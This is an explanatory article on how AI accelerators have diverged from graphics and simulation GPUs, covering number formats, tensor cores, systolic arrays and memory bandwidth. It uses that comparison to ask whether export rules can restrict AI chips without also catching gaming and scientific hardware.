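# How AI chips have diverged from graphics and scientific processors, and whether they can be restricted separately

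## What games, simulations and neural networks ask of a processor

An accelerator is a processor that works beside a computer's general-purpose chip, the CPU, and performs many arithmetic operations at once. The best-known kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU). Engineers first built GPUs to draw three-dimensional scenes in video games. Scientists then adopted them for simulations, which are numerical models of things like air flow, climate and molecules, and AI developers adopted them for neural networks. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming et al., 2026) reports that all five of the world's top supercomputers used GPUs by June 2025. By then, GPUs had also become the standard hardware for training and running AI models.

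This overlap complicates matters for governments that want to restrict AI chips. The United States limits exports of advanced AI chips to certain countries, but few people who favour such limits want to stop anyone from playing games or forecasting the weather. Whether a rule can restrict AI without restricting these other uses depends on how far the hardware for the three differs, which in turn depends on what each kind of program computes.

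### Rendering

A game stores its scene as a mesh of triangles, and the GPU turns the mesh into a picture many times a second. *NVIDIA Tesla* (Lindholm, Nickolls and colleagues, 2008) describes the steps. The GPU converts the corners of each triangle into screen coordinates. A circuit called the rasteriser finds which pixels the triangle covers. A small program then computes a colour for each of those pixels, largely by looking up textures (the images that make a surface look like brick or skin) and blending neighbouring samples. The GPU then compares depths, discards pixels that lie behind nearer ones and writes the rest to memory. In many newer games the GPU also traces rays. It follows a line from the viewer through a pixel and tests which triangles the line hits, which gives better shadows and reflections.

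A GPU computes the colour of each pixel separately, using programs that do not communicate with one another. A screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels has about two million of them, so a game at 60 frames a second needs about 124 million pixel colours each second. These calculations do not need much precision. A typical display shows 256 levels of each primary colour, so 32-bit arithmetic is ample, and most rounding errors disappear when the GPU draws the next frame.

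### Simulation

A flow simulation starts by dividing space into small boxes. *A differentiable software suite for accelerated simulation of turbulent flows* (Agdestein and Sanderse, 2026) presents software in which each box holds a pressure at its centre and velocities on its faces. At every time step, the program updates the velocities from the differences between neighbouring values. In this pattern, which programmers call a stencil, the program applies the same short formula at every grid point, using the values at that point and its neighbours.

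The pressure is harder to compute, because fluid must not appear or vanish anywhere, and that condition links all the boxes in one large system of equations. The program can solve the system with a Fourier transform, which splits the field into waves, or with methods for sparse matrices, which consist mostly of zeros. The matrix here is sparse because each box touches only its neighbours. By using memory carefully, Agdestein and Sanderse fitted a grid of 840 × 840 × 840 boxes, almost 600 million, on a single Nvidia H100, a data-centre GPU.

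Other sciences use other patterns of computation. A list by the computational scientist Phillip Colella, reproduced in a University of Delaware course, has seven: dense and sparse linear algebra, spectral methods such as the Fourier transform, interacting particles, structured and unstructured grids, and random sampling. Dense linear algebra, in which most matrix entries are not zero, matters most here because it is also the core of AI.

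The evidence so far suggests that simulations do rather little dense matrix work. In *Matrix Engines for High Performance Computing*, Domke, Vatai and colleagues (2020) profiled 77 benchmarks that stand in for supercomputer workloads. Only ten multiplied dense matrices or called a library for dense linear algebra. A machine that split its time equally among all 77 would spend about 3.5% of it on matrix multiplication. The big exception was Linpack, the benchmark behind the best-known ranking of supercomputers, which spent 77% of its time on matrix multiplication. That ranking is therefore a poor guide to what scientists run.

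Świrydowicz, Malaya and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result in a newer study, *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems*. They found no dominant double-precision matrix multiplication in ten of the eleven applications and benchmarks they examined. The exact share deserves little weight, because they work for AMD, which sells chips with strong double precision, and one of the eleven only measures memory bandwidth. Five of the eleven, including Linpack, also appear in some version among the older study's 77, so the two results are not fully independent. Still, the two teams reached the same broad result on different hardware, one using CPUs and the other GPUs.

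Programmers can also increase the share of dense matrix work in some simulations by restructuring the calculation. *Accelerating High-Order Finite Element Simulations at Extreme Scale with FP64 Tensor Cores* (2026) describes a code that breaks its calculation into many small dense products, with matrices only about ten numbers wide. It runs them on an Nvidia GPU's matrix units, which are circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers in one instruction. The problem was very sensitive to small errors, so the matrix units had to work in full double precision.

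### Floating-point numbers and rounding

Computers store most scientific and AI data as floating-point numbers, a binary version of scientific notation. Each number has a sign, a significand that holds the digits, and an exponent that says how far to shift them. The number 6.5, for example, is +1.625 × 2²: the sign is plus, the significand is 1.625 and the exponent is 2. More exponent bits allow larger and smaller numbers, and more significand bits allow finer steps between them. The formats take their names from their total length, so FP64, or double precision, uses 64 bits. Agdestein and Sanderse give these properties:

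| Format | Exponent bits | Significand bits | Relative rounding error | Largest number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 11 | 52 | about 10⁻¹⁶ | about 10³⁰⁸ |
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | about 10⁻⁷ | about 10³⁸ |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | about 10⁻³ | about 65,000 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | about 10⁻² | about 10³⁸ |

(BF16 is a 16-bit format, common in AI, that gives up precision for range.)

Short formats can give wrong answers even in simple addition. FP16 has only ten stored significand bits, so the next number it can represent after 2,048 is 2,050. If a computer adds 1 to 2,048 in FP16, the usual rounding rule returns the result to 2,048. The total stays at 2,048 even if the computer repeats the addition a million times.

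Rounding errors accumulate in simulations because each step starts from the result of the previous one. In a stable calculation, the accumulated error grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so after a million steps it is about a thousand times the error of one step. That is around 10⁻¹³ in FP64, 10⁻⁴ in FP32 and 1 in FP16, where the error is as large as the answer. Stencils make the error worse because they subtract nearly equal numbers, which cancels the leading digits but leaves the rounding errors.

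Agdestein and Sanderse tested the formats on a swirling flow with a known exact solution, using grids from 4 × 4 to 2,048 × 2,048 points. As the grid became finer, the error in FP64 kept falling at the theoretical rate, while the error in FP32 fell at first and then levelled off. FP16 gave large errors on every grid. They judge FP32 marginal but feasible for a second-order method with about a thousand points in each direction, and they cite a comparison of several turbulence codes in which FP32 and FP64 showed no significant difference. The common claim that simulation needs double precision is therefore a little too strong, although finer grids and higher-order methods do need it.

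### Neural networks

A neural network layer multiplies a list of input numbers by a matrix of learned weights and passes the results through a simple function. During training, the computer processes many inputs at once, so the list becomes a matrix too, and the main job is multiplying two large dense matrices.

In *Data Movement Is All You Need*, Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues (2020) measured how much of the work in a layer of BERT is matrix multiplication. BERT is an early language model built on the transformer design that today's language models also use. Matrix multiplication made up 99.8% of the arithmetic operations but only 61% of the running time. Normalisation steps, which rescale the numbers, took 25.5% of the time for 0.17% of the operations, and simple number-by-number steps took the rest. These small operations are slow because the GPU must fetch a lot of data to do very little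 arithmetic. A chip that only multiplied matrices would therefore be poorly suited even to AI.

Neural networks also tolerate rounding that would ruin a flow simulation. Each output is the sum of many products, so individual errors partly cancel. The end result is often a choice, such as which word comes next, and a small error seldom changes that choice. Training can also adjust the weights to compensate for coarse arithmetic. AI chips can therefore use very short number formats.

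A trained language model generates one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on those before it. The processor therefore works with long thin matrices or single columns instead of the large square matrices used in training. *Performance Modeling and Workload Analysis of Distributed Large Language Model Training* (2024) explains that arithmetic speed usually limits training, while memory access mostly limits token generation.

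### How one design came to serve all three

A modern GPU is a collection of identical blocks, which Nvidia calls streaming multiprocessors. Each block has a small, fast memory of its own and a vector unit, the GPU's general arithmetic unit, which applies one instruction to many separate numbers. In recent chips, each block also has several kinds of specialised circuit. A program runs as a very large number of threads, each of which computes one small result, and the hardware runs them in groups of 32 that execute the same instruction together. If some threads in a group take a different branch of the program, the multiprocessor has to run the branches one after another, with part of the group idle. This design suits work in which thousands of results are computed by the same steps, such as the pixels of an image, the boxes of a flow simulation or the entries of a matrix product.

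Early GPUs were less flexible. According to Lindholm and colleagues, who designed their more flexible successor at Nvidia, the first GPU, the GeForce 256 of 1999, had fixed circuits for each stage of drawing. Programmable stages followed from 2001, with about one processor for triangle corners to every three for pixels. No fixed ratio worked well, because large triangles left the corner processors mostly idle and small triangles left the pixel processors mostly idle. In November 2006 Nvidia's GeForce 8800 replaced both types with 128 identical programmable cores that could switch between the two jobs.

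The change was meant to improve graphics, but cores general enough for both jobs could also run other programs. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, its system for programming GPUs in C. Developers soon used it for computational chemistry, sparse matrix solvers and physics models, as ACM Queue reported at the time.

Nvidia next added hardware for science to its GTX200 chip of 2008, which it sold mainly for graphics. The chip had one double-precision (FP64) unit for every eight FP32 cores. *NVIDIA GTX200* (Tynefield, 2008) gives its peak vector rates as 1 TFLOPS (a trillion floating-point operations per second) in FP32 and 0.084 TFLOPS in FP64, so double precision was about twelve times slower from the start.

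The additions for AI came later. In 2016 Nvidia's Pascal generation gained native FP16 arithmetic, which programs previously had to imitate in software. In 2017 the Volta generation gained matrix units, which Nvidia calls tensor cores. In one clock cycle, each unit multiplied two 4 × 4 FP16 matrices and added a third, which takes 64 multiply-and-add operations. For the V100, the main Volta chip, Domke and colleagues list peak rates of 125 TFLOPS in FP16 on the matrix units, compared with 15.7 in FP32 and 7.8 in FP64 on the vector units.

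Up to this point Nvidia had mostly added circuits without removing others. The V100 had both the new matrix units and strong double precision. But chip area is limited, and Domke and colleagues point out that once transistors stop shrinking quickly, a new circuit has to replace something else. At that point the interests of the three groups of users began to conflict.

### Arithmetic intensity and the roofline rule

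Peak rates are a bad guide to real speed, because arithmetic units can only work on data that has reached them. Arithmetic intensity measures how much this matters for a given program. It is the number of arithmetic operations the program performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. In 2008 Williams, Waterman and Patterson, in *Roofline*, turned it into a simple rule:

attainable speed = the lesser of (peak arithmetic rate) and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

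On a graph, the rule looks like a roof, with a slope where memory sets the limit and a flat top where arithmetic does. The two meet at the ridge point, where intensity equals the peak arithmetic rate divided by the memory bandwidth. A program with lower intensity is memory-bound, and one with higher intensity is compute-bound.

A hypothetical GPU might have a memory bandwidth of 8 terabytes per second, a native FP64 vector peak of 40 TFLOPS and a dense FP16 matrix peak of 2,000 TFLOPS.

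- **A stencil in FP64.** Updating one point takes 8 operations and moves at least 16 bytes, one number in and one out, so the intensity is 0.5. Memory allows 8 × 0.5 = 4 TFLOPS, a tenth of the FP64 peak. Doubling the arithmetic rate would change nothing, whereas doubling the bandwidth would double the speed.
- **A large matrix product in FP16.** Multiplying two matrices of 3,000 × 3,000 takes 54 billion operations. If each matrix crosses the memory connection once, the traffic is 54 million bytes, and the intensity is 1,000. Memory would allow 8,000 TFLOPS, so the chip can run at its full 2,000.
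- **One token from a language model in FP16.** The GPU reads each two-byte weight and uses it for one multiplication and one addition, so the intensity is 1. The speed is at most 8 TFLOPS, or 0.4% of the peak. Serving 100 users at once lets the GPU use each weight 100 times per read, which raises the limit to about 800.

Real programs fall into the same order. Williams and colleagues found intensities of 0.17 to 0.25 for sparse matrices, 0.33 to 0.50 for a stencil and 1.09 to 1.64 for three-dimensional Fourier transforms. *Full Stack Optimization of Transformer Inference* (2023) gives 192 for one group of matrix products in BERT.

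As a first approximation, simulation needs memory bandwidth and AI needs arithmetic, although token generation is closer to simulation in needing bandwidth. The limit also depends on the chip. *KernelSight-LM* (2026) notes that the same operation can be memory-bound on one GPU and compute-bound on another. Matsuoka (2026) gives a current example in *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)*. Nvidia's B300 has the same 8 terabytes per second of bandwidth as the imaginary chip, but its native FP64 peak is only about 1.3 TFLOPS, so a stencil that the memory could support at 4 TFLOPS is limited to 1.3. Świrydowicz and colleagues take gaps like this as evidence that simulation still needs FP64 circuits. Matsuoka, who directs Japan's RIKEN supercomputing centre, argues that software can recover most of the lost precision using AI arithmetic.

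### Four families of chip

Manufacturers now sell accelerators of roughly four kinds.

| Family | Example | Native FP64 | Other marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming GPU | Nvidia RTX 4090 | Slow: 1/32 or 1/64 of the FP32 rate in some designs | Texture and ray-tracing units; cheaper graphics memory (GDDR) |
| Data-centre GPU | Nvidia B300 | About 1.2 TFLOPS, dense | Very fast matrix units for short formats; stacked high-bandwidth memory (HBM) |
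| GPU built for simulation | AMD MI430X, due in 2027 | High, in dedicated circuits | Supports AI work too |
| AI-only chip | Google TPU, Huawei Ascend | Little or none | Large matrix units; no rendering hardware |

Chips built for these different uses share some hardware. Gaming GPUs have contained matrix units since 2018, and some data-centre GPUs have ray-tracing units. Chips in the same family can also differ widely in FP64 performance, which matters to simulation scientists. Nvidia's B200 and B300 belong to the same generation, but the B200 has about 40 TFLOPS of dense FP64 on its matrix units, more than thirty times as much as the B300.

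### Separability, overreach and leakage

Separability is how far a rule can restrict AI computing without affecting rendering or simulation. It depends on both the rule and the hardware of the time, so it can change when either does. A rule can fail through overreach, which means restricting hardware or work it was meant to spare, such as a climate laboratory's supercomputer. It can also fail through leakage, which means missing what it was meant to restrict, such as a warehouse of gaming cards used to train language models.

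If a government banned exports of every chip with a memory bandwidth above 4 terabytes per second, it would stop the B300. The ban would also overreach by stopping simulation GPUs with fast memory, which scientists need because stencils and sparse matrices depend on bandwidth more than most AI training does. There would be leakage too, since gaming cards have matrix units but their slower memory would keep them under the limit. A lower limit would catch more gaming cards but harm more scientists and players, and a higher one would do the reverse. To reduce both errors, a rule has to target a feature that AI needs and the other uses do not. Based on the workloads above, the obvious candidate is dense matrix arithmetic in short formats.

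Even a perfect test of the hardware would leave some hard cases, because workloads have begun to combine simulation with neural networks. Agdestein and Sanderse wrote their flow software partly so that researchers could train a neural network inside the simulation to model turbulence too fine for the grid. A single run solves the equations of fluid motion in FP32 or FP64 and multiplies dense matrices of learned weights on the same GPU, often within the same time step.

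## Matrix units and short number formats

When a simulation contains a neural network, the GPU's vector units update the simulated velocities, while separate circuits called matrix units multiply the network's learned weights. Since 2017, Nvidia has sped up the matrix units far more than the vector units, partly by making the matrix units larger and partly by shortening the numbers they multiply.

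### One operation on a tensor core

Volta's tensor core computes D = A × B + C, where each letter stands for a 4 × 4 matrix. A and B hold FP16 numbers, while C and D can use FP16 or FP32. For each entry of D, the circuit multiplies the four numbers in a row of A by the four in a column of B and adds the four products to the matching entry of C. D has 16 entries, so the core does 64 multiply-and-adds in each clock cycle.

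Matrix C allows the unit to handle matrices much larger than 4 × 4. The program cuts them into blocks, multiplies the blocks pair by pair, and keeps the running total in C. Keeping this total in FP32 protects its accuracy. An FP16 significand has 11 bits, counting a leading 1 that the format does not store, so the product of two has at most 22 bits and fits in FP32's 24-bit significand. Only the additions therefore introduce rounding error.

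According to Nvidia (2017), the V100 has 80 streaming multiprocessors, each with eight tensor cores (Nvidia's matrix units) and a vector unit of 64 FP32 lanes. Each lane does one multiply-and-add per cycle and each tensor core does 64, so the eight tensor cores together are eight times as fast as the vector unit. At 1.53 GHz, counting each multiply-and-add as two operations, the V100 peaks at 15.7 TFLOPS in FP32 on the vector units and 125 TFLOPS in dense FP16 on the tensor cores.

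Most of the energy in a simple GPU instruction goes into preparing it. According to Dally (2023), in *Hardware for Deep Learning*, fetching and decoding an instruction and fetching the numbers it works on uses about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while one FP16 multiply-and-add uses 1.5. A tensor-core instruction also needs about 30 picojoules of preparation, but it does 64 multiply-and-adds, which together use 110. The total for each multiply-and-add falls from 31.5 picojoules to about 2.2. Dally, who is Nvidia's chief scientist, scaled these figures to an old 45-nanometre process, so the ratio matters more than the absolute values.

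The matrix unit also reads fewer numbers. Vector lanes would need three inputs for each of the 64 multiply-and-adds, or 192 in all. The tensor core needs only the 48 entries of A, B and C, because it uses each entry of A and B four times. Larger blocks reduce the reading further, because each number in a product of two 16 × 16 blocks is used in 16 multiplications.

### Google's systolic array

Google took the same idea much further in its first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), an AI-only chip that it began using in 2015. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes a grid of 256 × 256 cells, each multiplying two 8-bit integers and adding the result to a running total. At 700 MHz, the 65,536 cells reach a peak of 92 trillion integer operations per second.

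The grid is a systolic array, in which numbers move from cell to neighbouring cell in a steady rhythm. The chip first shifts the weights in from the top until each cell holds one. Inputs then enter from the left. In every cycle, each cell multiplies its input by its weight, adds the product to the total from the cell above, and passes the new total down and the input to the right.

A 2 × 2 grid of cells is enough to show the timing. Suppose the top row holds the weights 2 and 3, the bottom row holds 4 and 5, and the inputs are 10 for the top row and 1 for the bottom.

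- **Cycle 1:** the 10 meets the 2, and a total of 20 moves down.
- **Cycle 2:** the 1 meets the 4 and adds 4 to that total, so the first result, 24, leaves the grid. At the same time the 10 meets the 3, and a total of 30 moves down the second column.
- **Cycle 3:** the 1 meets the 5, and the second result, 35, leaves.

The next pair of inputs can follow one cycle behind, so a long list of inputs keeps every cell busy. Nothing goes back to memory on the way. The design is mainly meant to avoid that memory traffic because, as Jouppi and colleagues explain, reading a large on-chip memory takes much more power than arithmetic. The TPU reads an input once and uses it 256 times. One instruction can keep the grid busy for thousands of cycles, and the control circuits take up just 2% of the chip.

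Designers of systolic arrays can choose which numbers stay in the cells and which move through them. *A Computational Model for Tensor Core Units* (2019) treats Nvidia's tensor core as a systolic design too, but one in which both input matrices move, so it cannot keep one set of weights in place while inputs stream past. An earlier design, in *Deep Learning with Limited Numerical Precision* (2015), moves both inputs and keeps the running totals in the cells. An n × n grid of that kind takes k + 2n − 2 cycles to compute a product with an inner dimension of k. For n = 256 and k = 4,096, that is 4,606 cycles, about 12% more than the 4,096 it would take if the cells never waited for data.

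A large grid is wasteful when the matrices are small. The finite-element simulation in the previous section multiplies matrices about ten numbers wide, and a 10 × 10 matrix of weights would fill only 0.15% of the TPU's cells. Volta's programming interface offers an operation on 16 × 16 blocks, and about 24% of its multiply-and-adds would be useful for these matrices. Small matrix units are therefore more practical for science. The TPU's 8-bit numbers would also rule out this simulation, whatever the size of the grid.

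### Growth since 2017

The table gives peak rates in TFLOPS for Nvidia's main data-centre GPUs. All matrix rates are dense, meaning they include multiplications by zero.

| GPU | FP32, vector | FP16, matrix | Ratio to FP32 vector | Shortest floating-point format, matrix | Ratio to FP32 vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 15.7 | 125 | 8 | FP16: 125 | 8 |
| A100 (2020) | 19.5 | 312 | 16 | FP16: 312 | 16 |
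| H100 (2022) | 67 | 989 | 15 | FP8: about 2,000 | 30 |
| B300 (2025) | about 80 | about 2,500 | about 30 | FP4: 15,000 | about 190 |
| Rubin (2026) | 130 | 4,000 | 31 | FP4: 35,000 | 269 |

*SGEMM-cube* (Xue, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the FP16 and FP32 rates for the A100 and H100, and Nvidia gives the rates for Rubin. The B300's FP32 and FP16 rates are estimates. Its 20,480 FP32 lanes would reach about 80 TFLOPS at the H100's clock speed, and its FP16 rate should be 2,500 TFLOPS, half the 5,000 that Wccftech lists for dense FP8.

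Each generation gained speed in several ways at once. The H100 has 3.2 times the A100's FP16 matrix rate. According to TechInsights' *Nvidia Hopper Leaps Ahead*, Nvidia doubled the number of multipliers in each streaming multiprocessor. The number of multiprocessors also rose from 108 to 132, a factor of 1.22. That leaves a factor of 1.3, which matches the 30% that Wccftech's *NVIDIA Hopper H100 With 4th Gen Tensor Core Is Twice As Fast* attributes to clock speed. The ratio of matrix to vector speed hardly changed in that generation, because Nvidia also doubled the FP32 lanes in each multiprocessor.

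Rubin's gain is mostly in short formats. Its tensor cores take in longer strips of numbers along the inner dimension, which the two input matrices share and programmers call K. In an example from Nvidia, Blackwell, the generation that includes the B300, goes through a loop four times and Rubin only twice. The step was smaller for FP4. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) reports that the B300 could already handle 96 numbers along K. Rubin handles 128, which is 1.33 times as many. Rubin also has 224 multiprocessors to the B300's 160, a factor of 1.4. Together these explain most of the increase from 15,000 to 35,000 TFLOPS, and a higher clock speed would explain the rest.

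A high ratio of FP16 to FP32 performance is a design decision that AI does not force on every manufacturer. AMD's MI300X reaches 1,307 TFLOPS in FP16 and 163 in FP32, according to Xue and colleagues, so its ratio is still about 8, the same as the V100's.

Faster matrix units can also speed up AI only to a limited extent. In the BERT measurements by Ivanov and colleagues, matrix multiplication took 61% of a layer's running time. If it took no time at all, the whole layer would run only about 2.6 times as fast. Nvidia has had to speed up other circuits as well. Language models use a step called softmax, which turns scores into proportions with the exponential function. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference* reports that Rubin computes exponentials in 16-bit formats four times as fast as the first Blackwell chips, per multiprocessor and clock cycle.

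Advertised rates are often higher than those in the table because they assume sparsity. Since 2020, Nvidia's tensor cores have been able to skip half the multiplications if at least two numbers in every group of four are zero. Manufacturers count the skipped operations as though the chip had done them. The feature brought little practical benefit for weights. Ibarra and colleagues write that nobody used it because developers had to prune and retrain their models first. Rubin applies the pattern to intermediate results instead of weights, while the model is running, and its advertised 50,000 TFLOPS in FP4 depends on this. Nvidia has published no data on how much accuracy is lost.

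Comparisons that mix dense and sparse rates can easily mislead. The B200 and B300 are about equal in dense FP8, but Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* lists 4.5 PFLOPS (4,500 TFLOPS) for the B200 and 10 PFLOPS for the B300. The apparent doubling arises because the B200 figure is a dense rate and the B300 figure is almost certainly a sparse one.

### Why short numbers are fast

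A binary multiplier works like long multiplication on paper. It combines every bit of one significand with every bit of the other and adds up the results. Doubling the length of both significands quadruples the number of combinations, so the circuit's area grows roughly with the square of the significand's length, counting its unstored leading 1.

| Format | Significand bits | Square | Relative to FP4 |
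|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 53 | 2,809 | 702 |
| FP32 | 24 | 576 | 144 |
| FP16 | 11 | 121 | 30 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| FP4 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

The first TPU shows the same effect in integers. It runs at full speed when both numbers have 8 bits, at half speed when one has 16, and at quarter speed when both have 16.

The rule works well for the multiplier alone. Dally gives areas of 7,700 square micrometres for an FP32 multiplier and 1,640 for an FP16 one in the 45-nanometre process. The ratio is 4.7, close to the 4.8 that the rule predicts. But a matrix unit also contains adders, which shrink more slowly as the number format gets shorter. Dally's FP32 adder occupies 4,184 square micrometres, two and a half times the area of the FP16 multiplier whose results it might have to add. The rule also leaves out the circuits that handle exponents, the registers, the wiring and the memory.

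As a result, speeds rise much less than the squares suggest. The multiplier shrinks by a factor of about 7.6 from FP16 to FP8, but Del Sozzo and colleagues find that halving the number of bits usually just doubles the speed. A limit on the supply of data would explain this, because a connection of fixed width can deliver twice as many numbers when each is half as long.

Nvidia's latest chips no longer follow the doubling rule. The B300 is three times as fast in FP4 as in FP8, and Rubin is 4.4 times as fast in FP8 as in FP16. Nvidia has given the short formats more hardware than doubling would require. It has also taken hardware away from formats it considers less useful, including 8-bit integers, which AI used to rely on. The B200 performs about 4,500 trillion 8-bit integer operations per second, and the B300 only about 300 trillion.

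### The formats

Engineers label short formats by the number of exponent bits and stored significand bits. E4M3, for example, has four exponent bits and three stored significand bits (M stands for mantissa, an older word for significand). Each format also has one sign bit.

| Format | Exponent bits | Stored significand bits | Shared scale | Average bits per number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | None | 16 |
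| BF16 | 8 | 7 | None | 16 |
| TF32 | 8 | 10 | None | 19, in a 32-bit slot |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | Optional, in software | 8 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 5 | 2 | Optional, in software | 8 |
| MXFP4 | 2 | 1 | A power of two for every 32 numbers | 4.25 |
| NVFP4 | 2 | 1 | An FP8 number for every 16 numbers | 4.5 |

TF32 has a misleading name. It combines the range of FP32 with the precision of FP16 (Agullo, Anzt and colleagues, *Mixed-Precision Computing for Scientific Discovery*, 2026). A "32-bit" matrix rate quoted for an Nvidia GPU is usually a TF32 rate, so it is a poor guide to the chip's speed in real FP32 arithmetic.

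MXFP4 and NVFP4 are block-scaled formats, in which a small group of short numbers shares one scale factor. They need the scale factor because a four-bit (FP4) number can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, or the negative of one of these.

Suppose a group contains the weights 0.011, −0.024, 0.048 and 0.003. The largest has a magnitude of 0.048, and dividing it by 6, the largest FP4 value, gives a scale of 0.008.

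| Original | Divided by 0.008 | Nearest FP4 value | Decoded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.011 | 1.375 | 1.5 | 0.012 |
| −0.024 | −3 | −3 | −0.024 |
| 0.048 | 6 | 6 | 0.048 |
| 0.003 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.004 |

The smallest number is off by a third, but its absolute error is only 0.001. The large numbers matter most in a long sum, and they lose little accuracy.

The hardware does not have to decode each number before multiplying. If two groups have the scales s and t, then

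(s × a₁)(t × b₁) + (s × a₂)(t × b₂) + … = s × t × (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …)

so the matrix unit can multiply the short numbers directly and apply the scales once for each group. On an experimental 4-bit chip that Dally describes, scaling of this kind added 0.8% to the energy use.

The largest value in a group sets the scale for the whole group. If the group in the example also contained a weight of 1.0, the scale would rise to about 0.167. The three smallest weights would then round to zero, and 0.048 would round to 0.083. Small groups limit how many weights one large value can distort, which is one reason NVFP4 uses groups of 16.

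The other reason to prefer NVFP4 is its finer scale. MXFP4 scales must be powers of two. If the largest weight in a group is 0.030, the ideal scale is 0.005, but the nearest options are about 0.0039 and 0.0078. The smaller one cuts the weight to 0.023, and the larger one leaves the top of the FP4 range unused. NVFP4 can come much closer to 0.005, although it needs a second scale for the whole matrix to keep the group scales within the range of FP8. According to Dally's 2026 lecture in the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, NVFP4 with well-chosen scales is about as accurate as a 6-bit format.

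Rubin adds a format with even fewer bits, which Ibarra and colleagues describe. Each weight is a 3-bit index into a table of eight FP8 values, and 512 weights share one table. Developers can put the eight values wherever the weights cluster, instead of using FP4's fixed steps. A model with 2.8 trillion weights would take about 1,094 gigabytes in this format and 1,488 in MXFP4. The format saves memory and bandwidth but doesn't reduce the arithmetic, because the tensor core looks up the values and then multiplies in FP8.

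### Why neural networks tolerate this

Rounding every step of a calculation to one of FP4's 15 values would ruin the result. In practice, only the inputs to the multiplications are that short. The matrix unit adds up the products in a wider format, normally FP32, so the coarse rounding happens once per number and does not build up along the sum. The addition can still introduce errors. Xue and colleagues cite work showing that some tensor cores cut off surplus digits instead of rounding to the nearest value. This pushes every total slightly towards zero, so the errors do not average out.

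During training, the program usually also keeps a master copy of the weights in FP32. Each training step changes a weight by a tiny amount, and a short format would often round the change away, just as FP16 rounds 2,048 + 1 back to 2,048. Another remedy is stochastic rounding, in which the hardware rounds up or down at random, with a higher chance of choosing the nearer value. Since 2,049 lies halfway between 2,048 and 2,050, it becomes each of them half the time, and after many additions the total is right on average. *Deep Learning with Limited Numerical Precision* describes a simple circuit that does this by adding a random number to the result and dropping the surplus bits.

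The most important reason is probably that training can compensate for coarse arithmetic. At each step the program measures how wrong the network's output is. If rounding has pushed a weight too high, the effect shows up in the next measurement, and other weights can shift to make up for it.

Results from large training runs support the use of FP8 and, more tentatively, FP4. The Chinese company DeepSeek did most of the matrix multiplication for training its V3 model, released in December 2024, in FP8. In its tests on smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of a run in BF16. In 2025 Nvidia researchers trained a 12-billion-parameter language model on 10 trillion tokens in NVFP4 and got results close to those of an FP8 run. They kept some sensitive layers in higher precision and used stochastic rounding for part of the calculation. Nvidia sells the hardware, so it has an interest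 in the result. It has also committed itself commercially by listing a dense "NVFP4 training" rate among Rubin's main specifications.

Four-bit formats are already common for running finished models, which is easier than training them. The cloud company CoreWeave used one such format, NVFP4, to run DeepSeek's R1 model in the first public speed tests of Rubin.

### Why a long simulation often cannot

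A simulation accumulates rounding error, and no step compares its results with the correct solution and adjusts them. Friction and diffusion in the simulated fluid may damp some of this error.

Short formats also make the subtractions in a stencil less accurate. Air pressure at sea level is about 101,325 pascals, and a neighbouring box in a weather model might have 101,328. That 3-pascal difference drives the wind. In a block-scaled FP4 group, both numbers become 6 times the scale, so the difference becomes zero and the model calculates no wind from it. BF16 also loses the difference, because its steps are 512 pascals wide at this size, and FP16 cannot represent such large numbers at all. FP32 keeps the difference, because its steps are less than 0.01 pascals wide.

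A programmer can avoid this problem by storing only the departure from a standard pressure, but the departures differ widely in size from place to place, and block scaling works best when the numbers in a group are similar. Agullo and colleagues, a group of 40 specialists in numerical computing, still call block scaling a niche in scientific work because it needs regular data. They add that scientific programs rely more than AI does on accurate versions of other operations, such as division and square roots, which matrix units do not provide.

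Some simulations can still use short formats for part of their work. To solve a large system of equations, a program can compute a rough solution in FP16, measure the error in FP64, and solve again for a correction, repeating until the error is small enough. This method, called iterative refinement, uses feedback to correct errors, somewhat as training does. It works only for certain kinds of problems and still needs some high-precision arithmetic. Programs can also reproduce FP64 arithmetic by combining many short-format multiplications, but this takes extra operations.

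### Where the speed came from

The highest dense matrix rate of Nvidia's GPUs rose from 125 TFLOPS on the V100 to 35,000 TFLOPS on Rubin, a factor of 280 in nine years. The published specifications allow a rough breakdown of this increase by cause.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter formats | 8.8 | Rubin's FP4 rate divided by its FP16 rate |
| More silicon | 2 | Two dies of the largest printable size instead of one |
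| Denser manufacturing | 8 | From 21 to 168 billion transistors on each die |
| Larger share for matrix units, and higher clock speed | 2 | What remains |

The matrix unit's contribution appears small in this table only because the V100 already had one. The V100 was six times as fast in FP16 as Nvidia's previous data-centre GPU, the P100 of 2016, which reached about 21 TFLOPS on its vector units. More multiprocessors and a slightly higher clock speed account for a factor of about 1.5, and the tensor cores for the remaining factor of 4.

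These factors partly depend on each other. The denser process gave Nvidia the transistors for wider tensor cores, and part of the format gain comes from Nvidia's decision to favour FP8 and FP4 over FP16. If speed had only doubled with each halving of the bits, the format factor would be 4 instead of 8.8.

Dally's own accounts start in 2012, before matrix units, and include the gain from sparsity. In 2023 Dally divided a thousandfold gain into factors of 16 for number formats, 12.5 for complex instructions such as those of the tensor core, 2.5 for manufacturing and 2 for sparsity. In a 2026 lecture he extended the comparison to Blackwell and put the gain at 5,000-fold. Number formats contributed a factor of 32, manufacturing 3, sparsity 2 and the second die 2, which leaves about 13 for complex instructions. Without sparsity, the total gain would be 2,500-fold.

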